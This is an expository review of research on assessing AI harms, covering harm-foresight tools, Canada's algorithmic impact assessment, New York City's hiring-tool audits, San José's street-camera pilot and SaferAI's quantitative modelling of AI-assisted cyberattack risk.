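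The interns gave the form an average of 4.07 out of 5 for helping them identify negative effects, but only 3.67 for helping them prepare mitigations. All 15 would recommend it to other researchers, but only seven said they would use it again. Many found it too long, and some thought it did not suit their field. The test's main weakness is that it measured opinions. It had no comparison group, and Deng and colleagues did not analyse what the interns had written, because that would have revealed unpublished research. The interns felt they had found more harms, but we can't check whether those harms were important or whether the interns would have found them without the form.

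### Software that suggests harms

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test of Farsight, a tool for people who build applications by writing instructions for a language model. It shows them news stories about related AI failures and uses a language model to suggest how people might use the application, whom it would affect and how it might hurt them. For a program that detects toxic text, Farsight sometimes suggested that a personnel department might use the program to screen job applicants, which most users had not expected.

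Forty-two Google employees first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from an email summariser without help. They then assessed the toxic-text detector with one of three aids, each randomly assigned to 14 people: Farsight, a simpler version of Farsight, or a written guide compiled from existing resources. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. Those who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.4 more harms than they had at the start, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. The group with the written guide listed 0.1 fewer. All three groups had the same practice, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the gains. However, Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide tired some people, which would make the software look better by comparison.

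Some participants also changed whom they considered when looking for harms. One began by thinking about "protecting the AI company" and ended by thinking about the people who would use the product, moving from the viewpoint of a risk register to that of an impact assessment.

Seven people with experience in responsible AI then scored the harms for likelihood and severity, each on a scale from 1 to 4. The average scores did not change significantly after people used any of the tools. Even so, a longer list with the same average severity describes more harm in total. An average can also hide the discovery of a very serious harm. If someone lists four harms with severities of 3, 3, 2 and 2, then adds one rated 4 and one rated 1, the average stays at 2.5, although the harm rated 4 might be the only one that justified the exercise. The scale also stops at 4, so a lost job and a thousand deaths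 could receive the same score.

The scores were unreliable. Agreement between raters, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 means people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 means they agree perfectly. With scores this noisy, the study could easily have missed a real change in severity. Four of the seven raters had also co-written the paper, although they did not know which tool had produced which harm.

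The disagreement is also a problem for anyone who keeps a risk register. If experienced people can barely agree on likelihood and severity for a program that summarises articles, the register's ranking of risks will depend heavily on who does the scoring. More data would settle some of the participants' disputes but not others, such as whether it counts as a harm if students who don't use a mathematics tutor feel left behind.

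### People who think it does not apply to them

Most people who volunteer for research on AI harms presumably have some interest in the subject. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" is short for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted to study people without that interest. They spent about 22 hours observing meetings and interviewing staff at a technology organisation whose governance team offered templates, training and personal coaching. The data scientists largely ignored the templates. One team completed them after the work was done, to show its clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible harms, the data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

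Nahar and colleagues concluded that better forms would not help people who saw no reason to fill them in. They suspected that data scientists had grown numb to familiar news stories about race and gender, so they built software that writes short, alarming stories about the user's own system. In one, an algorithm that schedules maintenance keeps postponing repairs to a lift because few people use it, and the lift eventually traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

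They tested the stories on 29 practitioners. To avoid attracting only enthusiasts, they advertised a study of machine learning evaluation in general. Each participant assessed a project of their own against one of Microsoft's fairness goals without any stories, and then against another goal with either the alarming stories or plainer ones, also written by AI. These were the averages:

| | Plain stories | Alarming stories |
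|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in the second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The alarming stories tripled the time people spent, adding 11 minutes, and led them to list one more harm on average. People also listed more kinds of harm, which is more encouraging because those who repeat the same kind of harm in different words haven't learned much. Several people who were given the plain stories skimmed them, and one asked whether they could copy a story into the form. One participant who read the alarming stories called the risk "very implausible" but then admitted that their code-generation system could favour English.

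Participants spent part of the extra time reading, since they could ask for more stories, and one person read five. The group with the alarming stories had also been faster on the first task, which left more room for an increase. Two months later, the researchers asked most of the participants whether they had changed anything at work, and only nine replied. Six of the nine had read the alarming stories, and they described changes such as stricter data checks, but people who had made changes were probably more likely to answer.

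I would also worry about using the software to rank risks, because it selects stories for severity and surprise and never estimates how likely they are. An assessor might therefore spend the afternoon on the lift and overlook a duller fault that affects thousands of people. That is still an improvement for someone who would otherwise have written "no concerns".

### Bringing in outsiders

Employees may also miss harms because they have never been in the position of the people affected. *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2024) proposes asking those people directly. Organisers explain what a technology can do and how it may develop. Developers, other professionals and members of the public, including marginalised groups, then write short stories about its future effects. The writers explain the values behind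 their stories and suggest remedies. Analysts sort the harms into themes and can compare what different groups fear.

This method suits slow harms better than most forms do, because it asks people to imagine how life will change over time. A story set in a hospital fifteen years from now could describe doctors who never learned to read scans, which a checklist about one product's accuracy would probably miss. Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that paying a large sample of writers is expensive and that biased instructions will produce biased stories. They argue for the method but do not test it against an ordinary assessment. The number of stories that mention a harm is also little guide to how likely it is, because it measures how many people thought of it.

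Outsiders can also take part by reading the document, if they can understand it. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) condensed a long report into a card with short phrases, tables of risks and benefits, and contact details for complaints. They tested it online with 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public, using two supermarket systems. One system let shoppers pay by face recognition, and the other read number plates in the car park. Each person read a card about one system and a report about the other, and after reading each document wrote an email supporting or opposing the system it described.

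People finished faster and wrote better emails with the card than with the report. The public's emails scored 2.92 out of 5 with the card and 1.91 with the report, and the compliance experts' scored 3.59 and 2.31. Two of the researchers scored the emails without knowing which document each writer had used. However, they gave high marks for specific arguments about risks, benefits and mitigations, which the card sets out in an easily copied form. The scores don't measure whether people reached the right decision. Participants also didn't have to discover any harms, because the researchers had already listed them in both documents. If a clear card were based on a poor assessment, it would help people write persuasive emails about the wrong risks.

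A third possibility is to have outsiders carry out the assessment. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed interview questions for everyone from a system's leaders to its users, and a scale for grading both the development process and the resulting system. They tried these on a private firm's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, interviewing 11 people in all.

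According to the interviews, leaders at the firm had pushed for the tagging tool to show that they were doing something with AI, despite scant evidence that it was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted its intended users, and the designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The firm never put it into use. Kim and colleagues think an assessment at the start would have made the failure less costly. That is plausible, but they reached this view after the firm had abandoned the tool, when the fatal mistake was much easier to spot. They also did not collect the data needed to grade how well either system turned out.

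Six specialists in auditing and governance heard a ten-minute presentation of the method and mostly approved of it. One doubted that it would work as well for general-purpose AI. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with letting an outsider carry out such an assessment.

### From a list of harms to a safer product

None of these researchers followed a group of products to see whether better assessments led to fewer injuries or less discrimination. A longer list of harms helps only if somebody acts on it, and a company could still release the product unchanged. Most of the experiments are also limited as tests of foresight, because they count what people wrote without checking it against events. Researchers could test foresight by giving assessors the original plans for systems that later went wrong, using cases they would not recognise, and counting how many of the actual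 harms they foresaw.

There is even less evidence about the gravest harms. The experiments used summarisers, chatbots and supermarket cameras, and gave people at most a week for the task. Nobody in these studies had to judge a risk of mass death, or one that would take a decade to appear. A prompt that helps an engineer identify an overlooked group of customers may not help a biologist identify a new route to a pandemic.

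The interviews give some idea of what happens after somebody notices a harm. Before testing their form, Deng and colleagues interviewed the 25 company researchers who helped design it, most of whom worked for one of 12 technology companies. Many said that product teams should deal with any harm because those teams decide how to use the research. The researchers often couldn't influence that decision or even learn about it. One said that once a product team takes over, "you basically lose control". Another said that confidentiality agreements between teams kept them from knowing whether a product would include their work.

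This arrangement leaves a gap in responsibility, because the researcher who knows the method's weaknesses doesn't know how it will eventually be used, and the product team may not know about those weaknesses. One researcher wanted to attend early product meetings to warn of possible harms. This would take little effort and might achieve more than adding another page to the form.

Teams were also short of time. One interviewee's team usually put off discussing harms until a project was about to become part of a product, because it had other priorities. By then, changing the design is likely to cost more. Another team had built an image-recognition system that treated gender as strictly male or female. The team was uncomfortable releasing it before fixing the problem, but felt pressure from inside the company to do so.

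Some people kept quiet because they feared for their careers. One researcher said that earlier layoffs of AI ethics staff had discouraged them and their colleagues from raising possible harms with managers. A junior researcher working on face-swapping software had thought about how people, especially those under 18, might misuse it, but said nothing because they didn't want to be a "buzz killer" when their manager was excited. In such cases, someone has foreseen the harm, which is the first condition for managing it, but the process still fails.

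Deng and colleagues recruited a small number of people, largely through personal contacts and mailing lists, so these accounts don't show how common each problem is. But Nahar and colleagues saw similar problems in their fieldwork. At the organisation they observed, client deadlines came first, and one developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the company made her.

Making assessments compulsory would at least get the forms filled in, but their quality may depend more on who reads them. One specialist told Deng and colleagues that assessments at their organisation improved drastically once researchers learned that their managers and some senior executives would read them. Some of the students in Johnson and Heidari's classroom complained that they did not know who would review their answers or how. An attentive reader gives people a reason to write carefully but may not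 encourage them to be frank, since the reader may be the same excited manager whom the junior researcher did not want to disappoint.

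## What completed assessments show in Canada, New York City and San José

Some governments have required assessments and published the results, so researchers can examine forms that officials and employers filled in for real systems. Since 2019, Canada has required federal departments to complete assessments, and since 2023, New York City has required employers to have their hiring tools audited. San José ran an assessment with local residents while testing street cameras used to detect, among other things, people living in their cars.

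All of these efforts fell short, for reasons that need different fixes. If a form has no question about a harm, stricter enforcement will only produce more forms with the same gap. A better form won't help much when most systems never go through the process or nobody checks the answers.

### How Canada scores a system

A Canadian federal department that wants software to make an administrative decision, or to help an official make one, has to complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. This is an online questionnaire, and one of the forms that Johnson and Heidari tried on students. It has 65 questions about risk in six areas, and each answer carries points. Here are the maximum scores, with an invented example of software that sorts applications for a disability benefit:

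| Risk area | Maximum | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Project (reasons for automating, people served) | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 8 | 4 |
| Impact (on rights, health, income and so on) | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 55 | 27 |
| Total (raw impact score) | 169 | 90 |

Another 41 questions cover mitigation, such as consulting outsiders or keeping an audit trail, and are worth up to 77 points. A department deducts 15% from its raw impact score if it earns at least 62 of those points (80%), and nothing otherwise. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels. Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75%, and Level IV (very high) anything above that.

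The benefit software has a raw score of 90, or 53%, which puts it at Level III. Earning up to 61 mitigation points doesn't change the score, but earning 62 reduces it to 76.5, or 45%, which moves the software down to Level II.

The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. Suppose six of the example's 90 points came from questions about applicants' health, which the department had never looked into. The raw score would be 84, just under 50%, and the software would be at Level II even before mitigation was counted. A department can therefore reduce its duties by investigating less. Scoring unknown answers as the worst case would give departments a reason to investigate.

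At every level, the department must consult its lawyers before development starts, test the system, monitor the results and give people a way to challenge decisions. Other requirements, including those for peer review and human involvement, get stricter as the level rises. The department fills in the form at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the second version. It doesn't have to abandon the project, whatever the score.

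### The visa triage assessment

Canada's immigration department completed this form for software that sorts applications for temporary resident visas. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the published assessment with what visa applicants wrote on Reddit.

The software sorts applications by complexity and can find an applicant eligible in some cases. Only officers can refuse an applicant, and they make every final decision. They don't see the sorting rules or the software's analysis, which should keep both from influencing them. The system scored Level II, which requires peer review, records of consultation, quarterly reviews, basic tests for bias, and ways for staff to override the software and for applicants to seek redress.

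Peer reviewers from the National Research Council identified the model as a decision tree, a series of simple branching rules, and praised its transparency. They also suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain.

The form itself gave the public much less information. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long answer, and most of the rest are yes-or-no or multiple choice. The department reported that it tests for bias and logs overrides, but many of the underlying documents are not public. It rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", reasoning that the software only sorts and approves, and follows immigration law.

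Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums. About 5% of them, or roughly 160, dealt specifically with these visas. One person wrote that a friend who needed a visa for a four-hour layover in Canada had reported C$1,500 for the stay, and an officer refused the application because of insufficient assets. Others guessed at how much money was enough, or whether a US visa would speed things up. Many were waiting, and one said the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth, but they had already been refused once, and she didn't know whether to apply again now or wait until the following year.

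The form covers how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse it, but much of the harm in these posts came before the decision, when people could not plan a birth or accept a job. A department could answer every question honestly and still miss this harm, which is a weakness of the method. In Metcalf and colleagues' terms, the form's "impact" was a poor stand-in for the harm.

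The posts are weaker evidence about the software. Das and colleagues don't treat them as representative, and people who are approved quickly have less reason to post. The posts don't show that the software made anyone wait longer. It may have shortened the wait for everyone by reducing officers' work on easy cases, although Das and colleagues argue that most of the time saved goes to people whose applications were simple anyway. The department could settle much of this by publishing waiting times for simple and complex applications from before and after it introduced the software.

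### What the federal register leaves out

In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of AI systems, with 409 entries from 42 organisations. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all of them. The entries contain plenty of information about what the tools do and how much time they should save, but rarely explain how departments train staff to use them. Many tools classify or summarise material, which always involves some error, yet their entries mention no limitations. About a quarter of all entries don't specify what data the system uses.

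One of the more serious entries is for a tool that the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, and its entry has almost nothing about how officers check a flag before acting on it.

Das and colleagues also found few completed impact assessments among the entries. They cite a separate count by Western University's Starling Centre, in which only 4% of 303 automated government tools (about 12) had a public assessment.

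The 4% figure doesn't measure law-breaking. About 86% of the systems in the register are for government employees, and the duty to assess presumably doesn't apply to a program that translates memos, because it makes no decision about anybody. But an outsider often can't tell which of the remaining tools should have had an assessment.

Immigration officers, for example, have used a program called Chinook since 2018 to condense visa files into a simplified view, and lawyers have complained that it leads to generic refusals. The government says Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. It does not appear in the register under that name. Better questions on the assessment form would not help with Chinook, because the gap is in which programs the assessments cover.

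### What New York City requires

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers decide whether the law covers their software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses an automated tool to choose among candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human's conclusion, so two companies can use identical software and only one of them needs an audit.

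The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

*Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. Under the "four-fifths rule", US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of discrimination.

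Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing that number, although the employer may be violating other discrimination laws. The audit also does not cover age, disability or pregnancy. The retailer whose tool marked people down for career gaps could have completed the whole procedure without discovering the problem, unless the gaps were much more common in one sex or ethnic group.

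Impact ratios can also fail to show disparities when a tool gives each candidate a score, because the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cutoff the employer uses. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, meaning the rates are equal. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

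### The missing audits

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

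It would be easy to conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law, but Wright and colleagues warn against this. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may use one and have decided that the law does not apply. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have posted the report somewhere the students did not look. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that complied but can't count those that didn't. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. (The sample also leaned towards companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it says little about shops and warehouses.)

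Some employers were probably hiding bad results. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers with bad results had a financial incentive to do this. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fine for not complying is at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. It did not reply when the researchers asked about it, though it may just have stopped using the tool in New York.

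The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors in the companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that.

### What the published audits measured

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

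This does not contradict the earlier finding of nine in 386, because the two counts measure different things. The reports in the earlier study had about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one that did. A single low ratio can therefore be due to chance, particularly for a small group, so an auditor would need to see whether it recurs the following year. That is often impossible. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some organisations had overwritten the old report by posting the new one at the same address.

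Missing data is the larger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several, the people with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Suppose the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women also included 50 applicants whose sex was not recorded. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 150, or 0.27, and their impact ratio would be 0.53. If the tool advanced all 50, the ratio would be 1.2. The audit would report 0.8 in both cases because it would leave these applicants out.

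Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that disclosed how many applicants were missing. Under the extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, though they acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28%, which still makes a clean audit hard to trust.

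Some audits were only loosely connected to the tool being audited. The rules allow an auditor to use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will show almost no bias regardless of what the tool does. The rules also let employers pool their data with data from the software company's other customers, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

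### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency responsible for the law, relied on complaints to enforce it. This was unlikely to work, because applicants usually learn that a tool was involved only if the employer decides that the law applies and sends a notice. Even people who tried to complain might not have reached the agency. According to DLA Piper's account of the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit, the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of them never reached the agency.

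The agency had also looked at the posted audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. Nobody has established that all 17 were violations, but a difference that large suggests that the agency's review was careless. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

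Better enforcement would fix only part of this. If the city caught every employer that failed to post an audit, job seekers would have many more reports to read, but this law would still allow the random test scores, the pooled data, the unrecorded applicants and a ratio of 0.3. New York also needed a better audit method, though that alone would have achieved little when a complaint had a one-in-four chance of reaching the right office. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) now requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

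### San José's street cameras

San José's assessment used conversations with residents, whereas Canada used a questionnaire and New York a statistical test. In July 2023 the city council told staff to find out whether software could help enforce a 72-hour limit on street parking. Starting that December, a city car with cameras drove through one district, and four companies used software to search the footage for potholes, rubbish and vehicles that people might be living in. Governing's *San Jose Is Using AI to Detect Homeless Camps. Will It Work?* reports that officials said they wanted to know where to send outreach teams. The council was also planning to ban recreational vehicles near schools and create new towing zones, so people living in such vehicles had reason to worry about how the city would use the information.

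The city's privacy office had asked the research institute Data & Society to run an impact assessment with community organisations during the pilot. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) reports that many residents feared the city would use the cameras to punish people for living in vehicles instead of helping them find housing. Residents also asked what the system was for and whether the city was doing enough about the rents that had put people on the street.

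A test of accuracy would have missed this concern. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the software was 12.5% accurate at detecting lived-in vehicles, compared with 97% for potholes. An engineer would try to raise the 12.5%, but if the city meant to tow people's homes, better detection would make things worse for the people living in them.

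The same lab at Data & Society has run two other assessments, one on support for survivors of gender-based violence in South Africa and one with a wellness company in San Francisco. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* reports that participants needed no expertise in AI to challenge a system's purpose. They raised the risks of retraumatising survivors and of people becoming dependent on a wellness chatbot.

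The San José assessment identified an important harm, but for a time it led to no visible change. *The Guardian* then ran a front-page story about the pilot that raised many of the same concerns, and the public reacted fiercely. Young and Kneese say the city then moved away from detecting encampments and lived-in vehicles and towards road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment. They give the newspaper most of the credit for the change. Their account is more believable because they ran the assessment and had every reason to claim more of the credit themselves.

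It is still unclear what caused the change or how complete it was. The U.S. Department of Transportation's summary says the city dropped encampment detection because of limited capacity and privacy concerns, and poor accuracy on lived-in vehicles would have been a reason to stop detecting those too. In September 2025, well after the change of direction, the City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025) still listed lived-in vehicles among what the cameras' software was trained to spot. A later report on the second phase, StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects*, mentions potholes, dumping and debris but not lived-in vehicles.

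The residents' findings had no legal force, so the city could have carried on regardless. Young and Kneese recommend that assessors report directly to senior officials and hold some sessions in public. City staff told them that publishing the assessment earlier would have answered some of the newspaper's concerns. Young and Kneese also suggest working with journalists, but admit that cities might then refuse assessors the cooperation they need to see a system at all.

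### Who can use a published assessment

The published documents have been of little use to job seekers. Students in Wright and colleagues' study clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages per employer and usually found nothing. None of the audit reports they found explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

Specialists can do more with these assessments. An immigration lawyer whose client was refused can learn from the visa assessment that the software cannot refuse anyone, so any challenge should focus on the officer's reasoning. The assessment also shows that the department keeps audit trails and logs of overrides, which the lawyer can request. Chinook has no entry under its own name in the register, so lawyers have had to infer its role from the wording of refusal letters.

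The duty to publish has also changed what some employers do. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers avoided the tools because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. It is unclear whether applicants are better off, because a human recruiter will read their applications instead, and no law requires the employer to publish that recruiter's impact ratios.

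Because the companies had posted their audits publicly, the Comptroller's staff could also check the city agency's work, and they found 17 potential problems where the agency had found one. Gerchick and colleagues want future laws to go further and require employers to send every audit to a central public archive, in a standard format, and to keep old audits online.

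## Attempts to calculate the risk from advanced AI

New York's auditors could count applicants whom a hiring tool had already scored, but researchers estimating the risk of an AI-assisted disaster that has not happened have no such data. They usually start by measuring how well an AI model does on a test, such as a set of hacking puzzles, and then try to estimate how much more harm people could do with the model's help.

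A model that solves hard hacking puzzles adds to crime only if criminals obtain it, use it on real targets and succeed, and the damage depends on whom they attack. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that capability scores should be inputs to a risk model, not its output, although most frontier developers set their thresholds in terms of capability. The paper calls for researchers to combine scenarios that trace each step from an AI's abilities to harm with estimates of how likely and severe that harm would be. These two kinds of work are usually done separately.

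### SaferAI's six steps

Most of that team works at SaferAI, a research organisation that has also tried to quantify AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's method in six steps. The small invented example below applies them.

1. **Choose scenarios.** A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. SaferAI's lists for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so analysts keep those that are common, realistic and likely to change with AI. In this example, criminal gangs break into companies, encrypt their files and demand a ransom.
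2. **Break each scenario into parameters.** These are the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. The gangs have to get into the network, spread through it, and encrypt the files before anyone stops them. The chance for each step assumes that the earlier ones succeeded.
3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** Suppose past incidents suggest 100 gangs, 10 attempts each a year, chances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the three steps, and $5 million in damage per success. That makes 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and $100 million in damage a year.
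4. **Pick indicators.** The analysts need a measurable sign of how much an AI model could help. SaferAI uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap to run on every new model.
5. **Estimate the change due to AI.** Experts look at a benchmark task and estimate each parameter on the assumption that this is the hardest task the AI can reliably do. Suppose they raise the chance of the last step from 0.1 to 0.3. There are now 60 successes a year and $300 million in damage, so AI adds $200 million.
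6. **Combine the estimates.** The experts give ranges as well as best guesses, and a computer simulation works out what those ranges imply for the total.

Breaking the risk into parameters lets an analyst estimate how much damage a safeguard would prevent, which a capability score alone cannot show. Suppose the AI developer keeps 80 of the 100 gangs from using its model. Those 80 still cause $80 million in damage a year by their old methods, and the other 20 cause $60 million using the model. The total is $140 million, so the safeguard prevents $160 million of the $200 million in damage that AI would have added.

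All of these figures depend on the estimate without AI, and the data for it are poor. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. SaferAI has specialists review its estimates. To test this review, Murray and colleagues sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer, and honest mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones.

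### How uncertain inputs widen the answer

Suppose that four inputs in the example are uncertain: the number of gangs, the attempts per gang, the chance of the last step and the damage per success. Each is equally likely to be half the best guess or twice the best guess. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a value for each input at random, multiplies everything together, and repeats this thousands of times. The results would look like this:

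| Expected damage per year | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| $19 million | 6% |
| $75 million | 25% |
| $300 million | 38% |
| $1.2 billion | 25% |
| $4.8 billion | 6% |

No input is wrong by more than a factor of two, but the highest result is 256 times the lowest. The average result is $732 million, more than twice the best guess, because doubling a number changes it by more than halving it does. If a regulator had set a limit of $1 billion, the analyst could say only that the risk has a 31% chance of exceeding it.

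The simulation also assumes that the four errors are unrelated. But if AI helps criminals more than the experts think, more gangs may start attacking, each may attack more often, and more of their attacks may succeed. In the extreme case, the four inputs are either all too high or all too low. Half the runs then give $19 million and half give $4.8 billion, and the average rises to $2.4 billion.

SaferAI partly addresses this problem by taking all the inputs for each run from the same expert, so a pessimist's estimates are not mixed with an optimist's. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although a crime that succeeds more often should attract more criminals.

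They also expect to underestimate heavy-tailed losses, because their experts give a range only for the average damage. They recommend modelling the rare, enormous attacks separately.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. Its indicators were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Neither benchmark measures how well an AI can deceive people, so the phishing estimates are based on tests of a different skill.

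The team asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. They estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, because even that required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented specialists. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

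With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. Expected damage rose further with a hypothetical AI that could do every task in both benchmarks. The increases came mainly from AI's effect on the number of attackers in some scenarios, and on their success rate or the damage they did in others.

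In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the damage. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the decrease came from how they stated their uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attacks, the study calculates the average as

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

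Suppose the most likely number of attacks without AI is 10, with a range from 1 to 100 and an average of 23.5. A simulated expert then gives a most likely number of 11 with AI, with a range from 5 to 20 and an average of 11.5. The most likely number has gone up, but the average has fallen by about half because the simulated expert's range leaves out the high values. Murray and colleagues found this kind of narrowing in their results.

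Human and simulated experts both estimated one scenario, so their answers could be compared directly. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. These differences compound because the quantities are multiplied together. If the numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars per attack are each 70% too low, the total is too low by a factor of 37. In some comparisons, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

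This doesn't show that the humans were right. One gave a figure for a world with AI that was a third of the figure for a world without it, apparently because they had overlooked that baseline. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was supposed to be. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, which makes no sense if that AI can do everything the weaker one can.

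The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not improve their methods in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates, but leaving out rare, huge losses lowers them, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### What a benchmark score means to experts

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025), an earlier SaferAI study, shows why experts disagree even when they have the same test results. The experts considered one step in an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group already past the first stage tries to create and deploy malware. Forecasters had put the group's chance of success at this step at 25% without AI. The experts looked at five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human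 teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI could solve.

The researchers invited twenty experts, and nine came to a two-hour online workshop. Two had to leave halfway through, and the researchers excluded two others who had misunderstood the question, so only five people's estimates counted for the hardest task. The researchers concluded that the AI models of early 2025 raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that an AI that could solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

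That last range is wide largely because the experts worked in two groups. On the hardest task, the three in one group said 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two in the other both said 38%. The first group thought many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI that could solve such hard problems would help them a great deal. The second group thought that real malware development involves many connected problems, unlike a neat puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use AI well.

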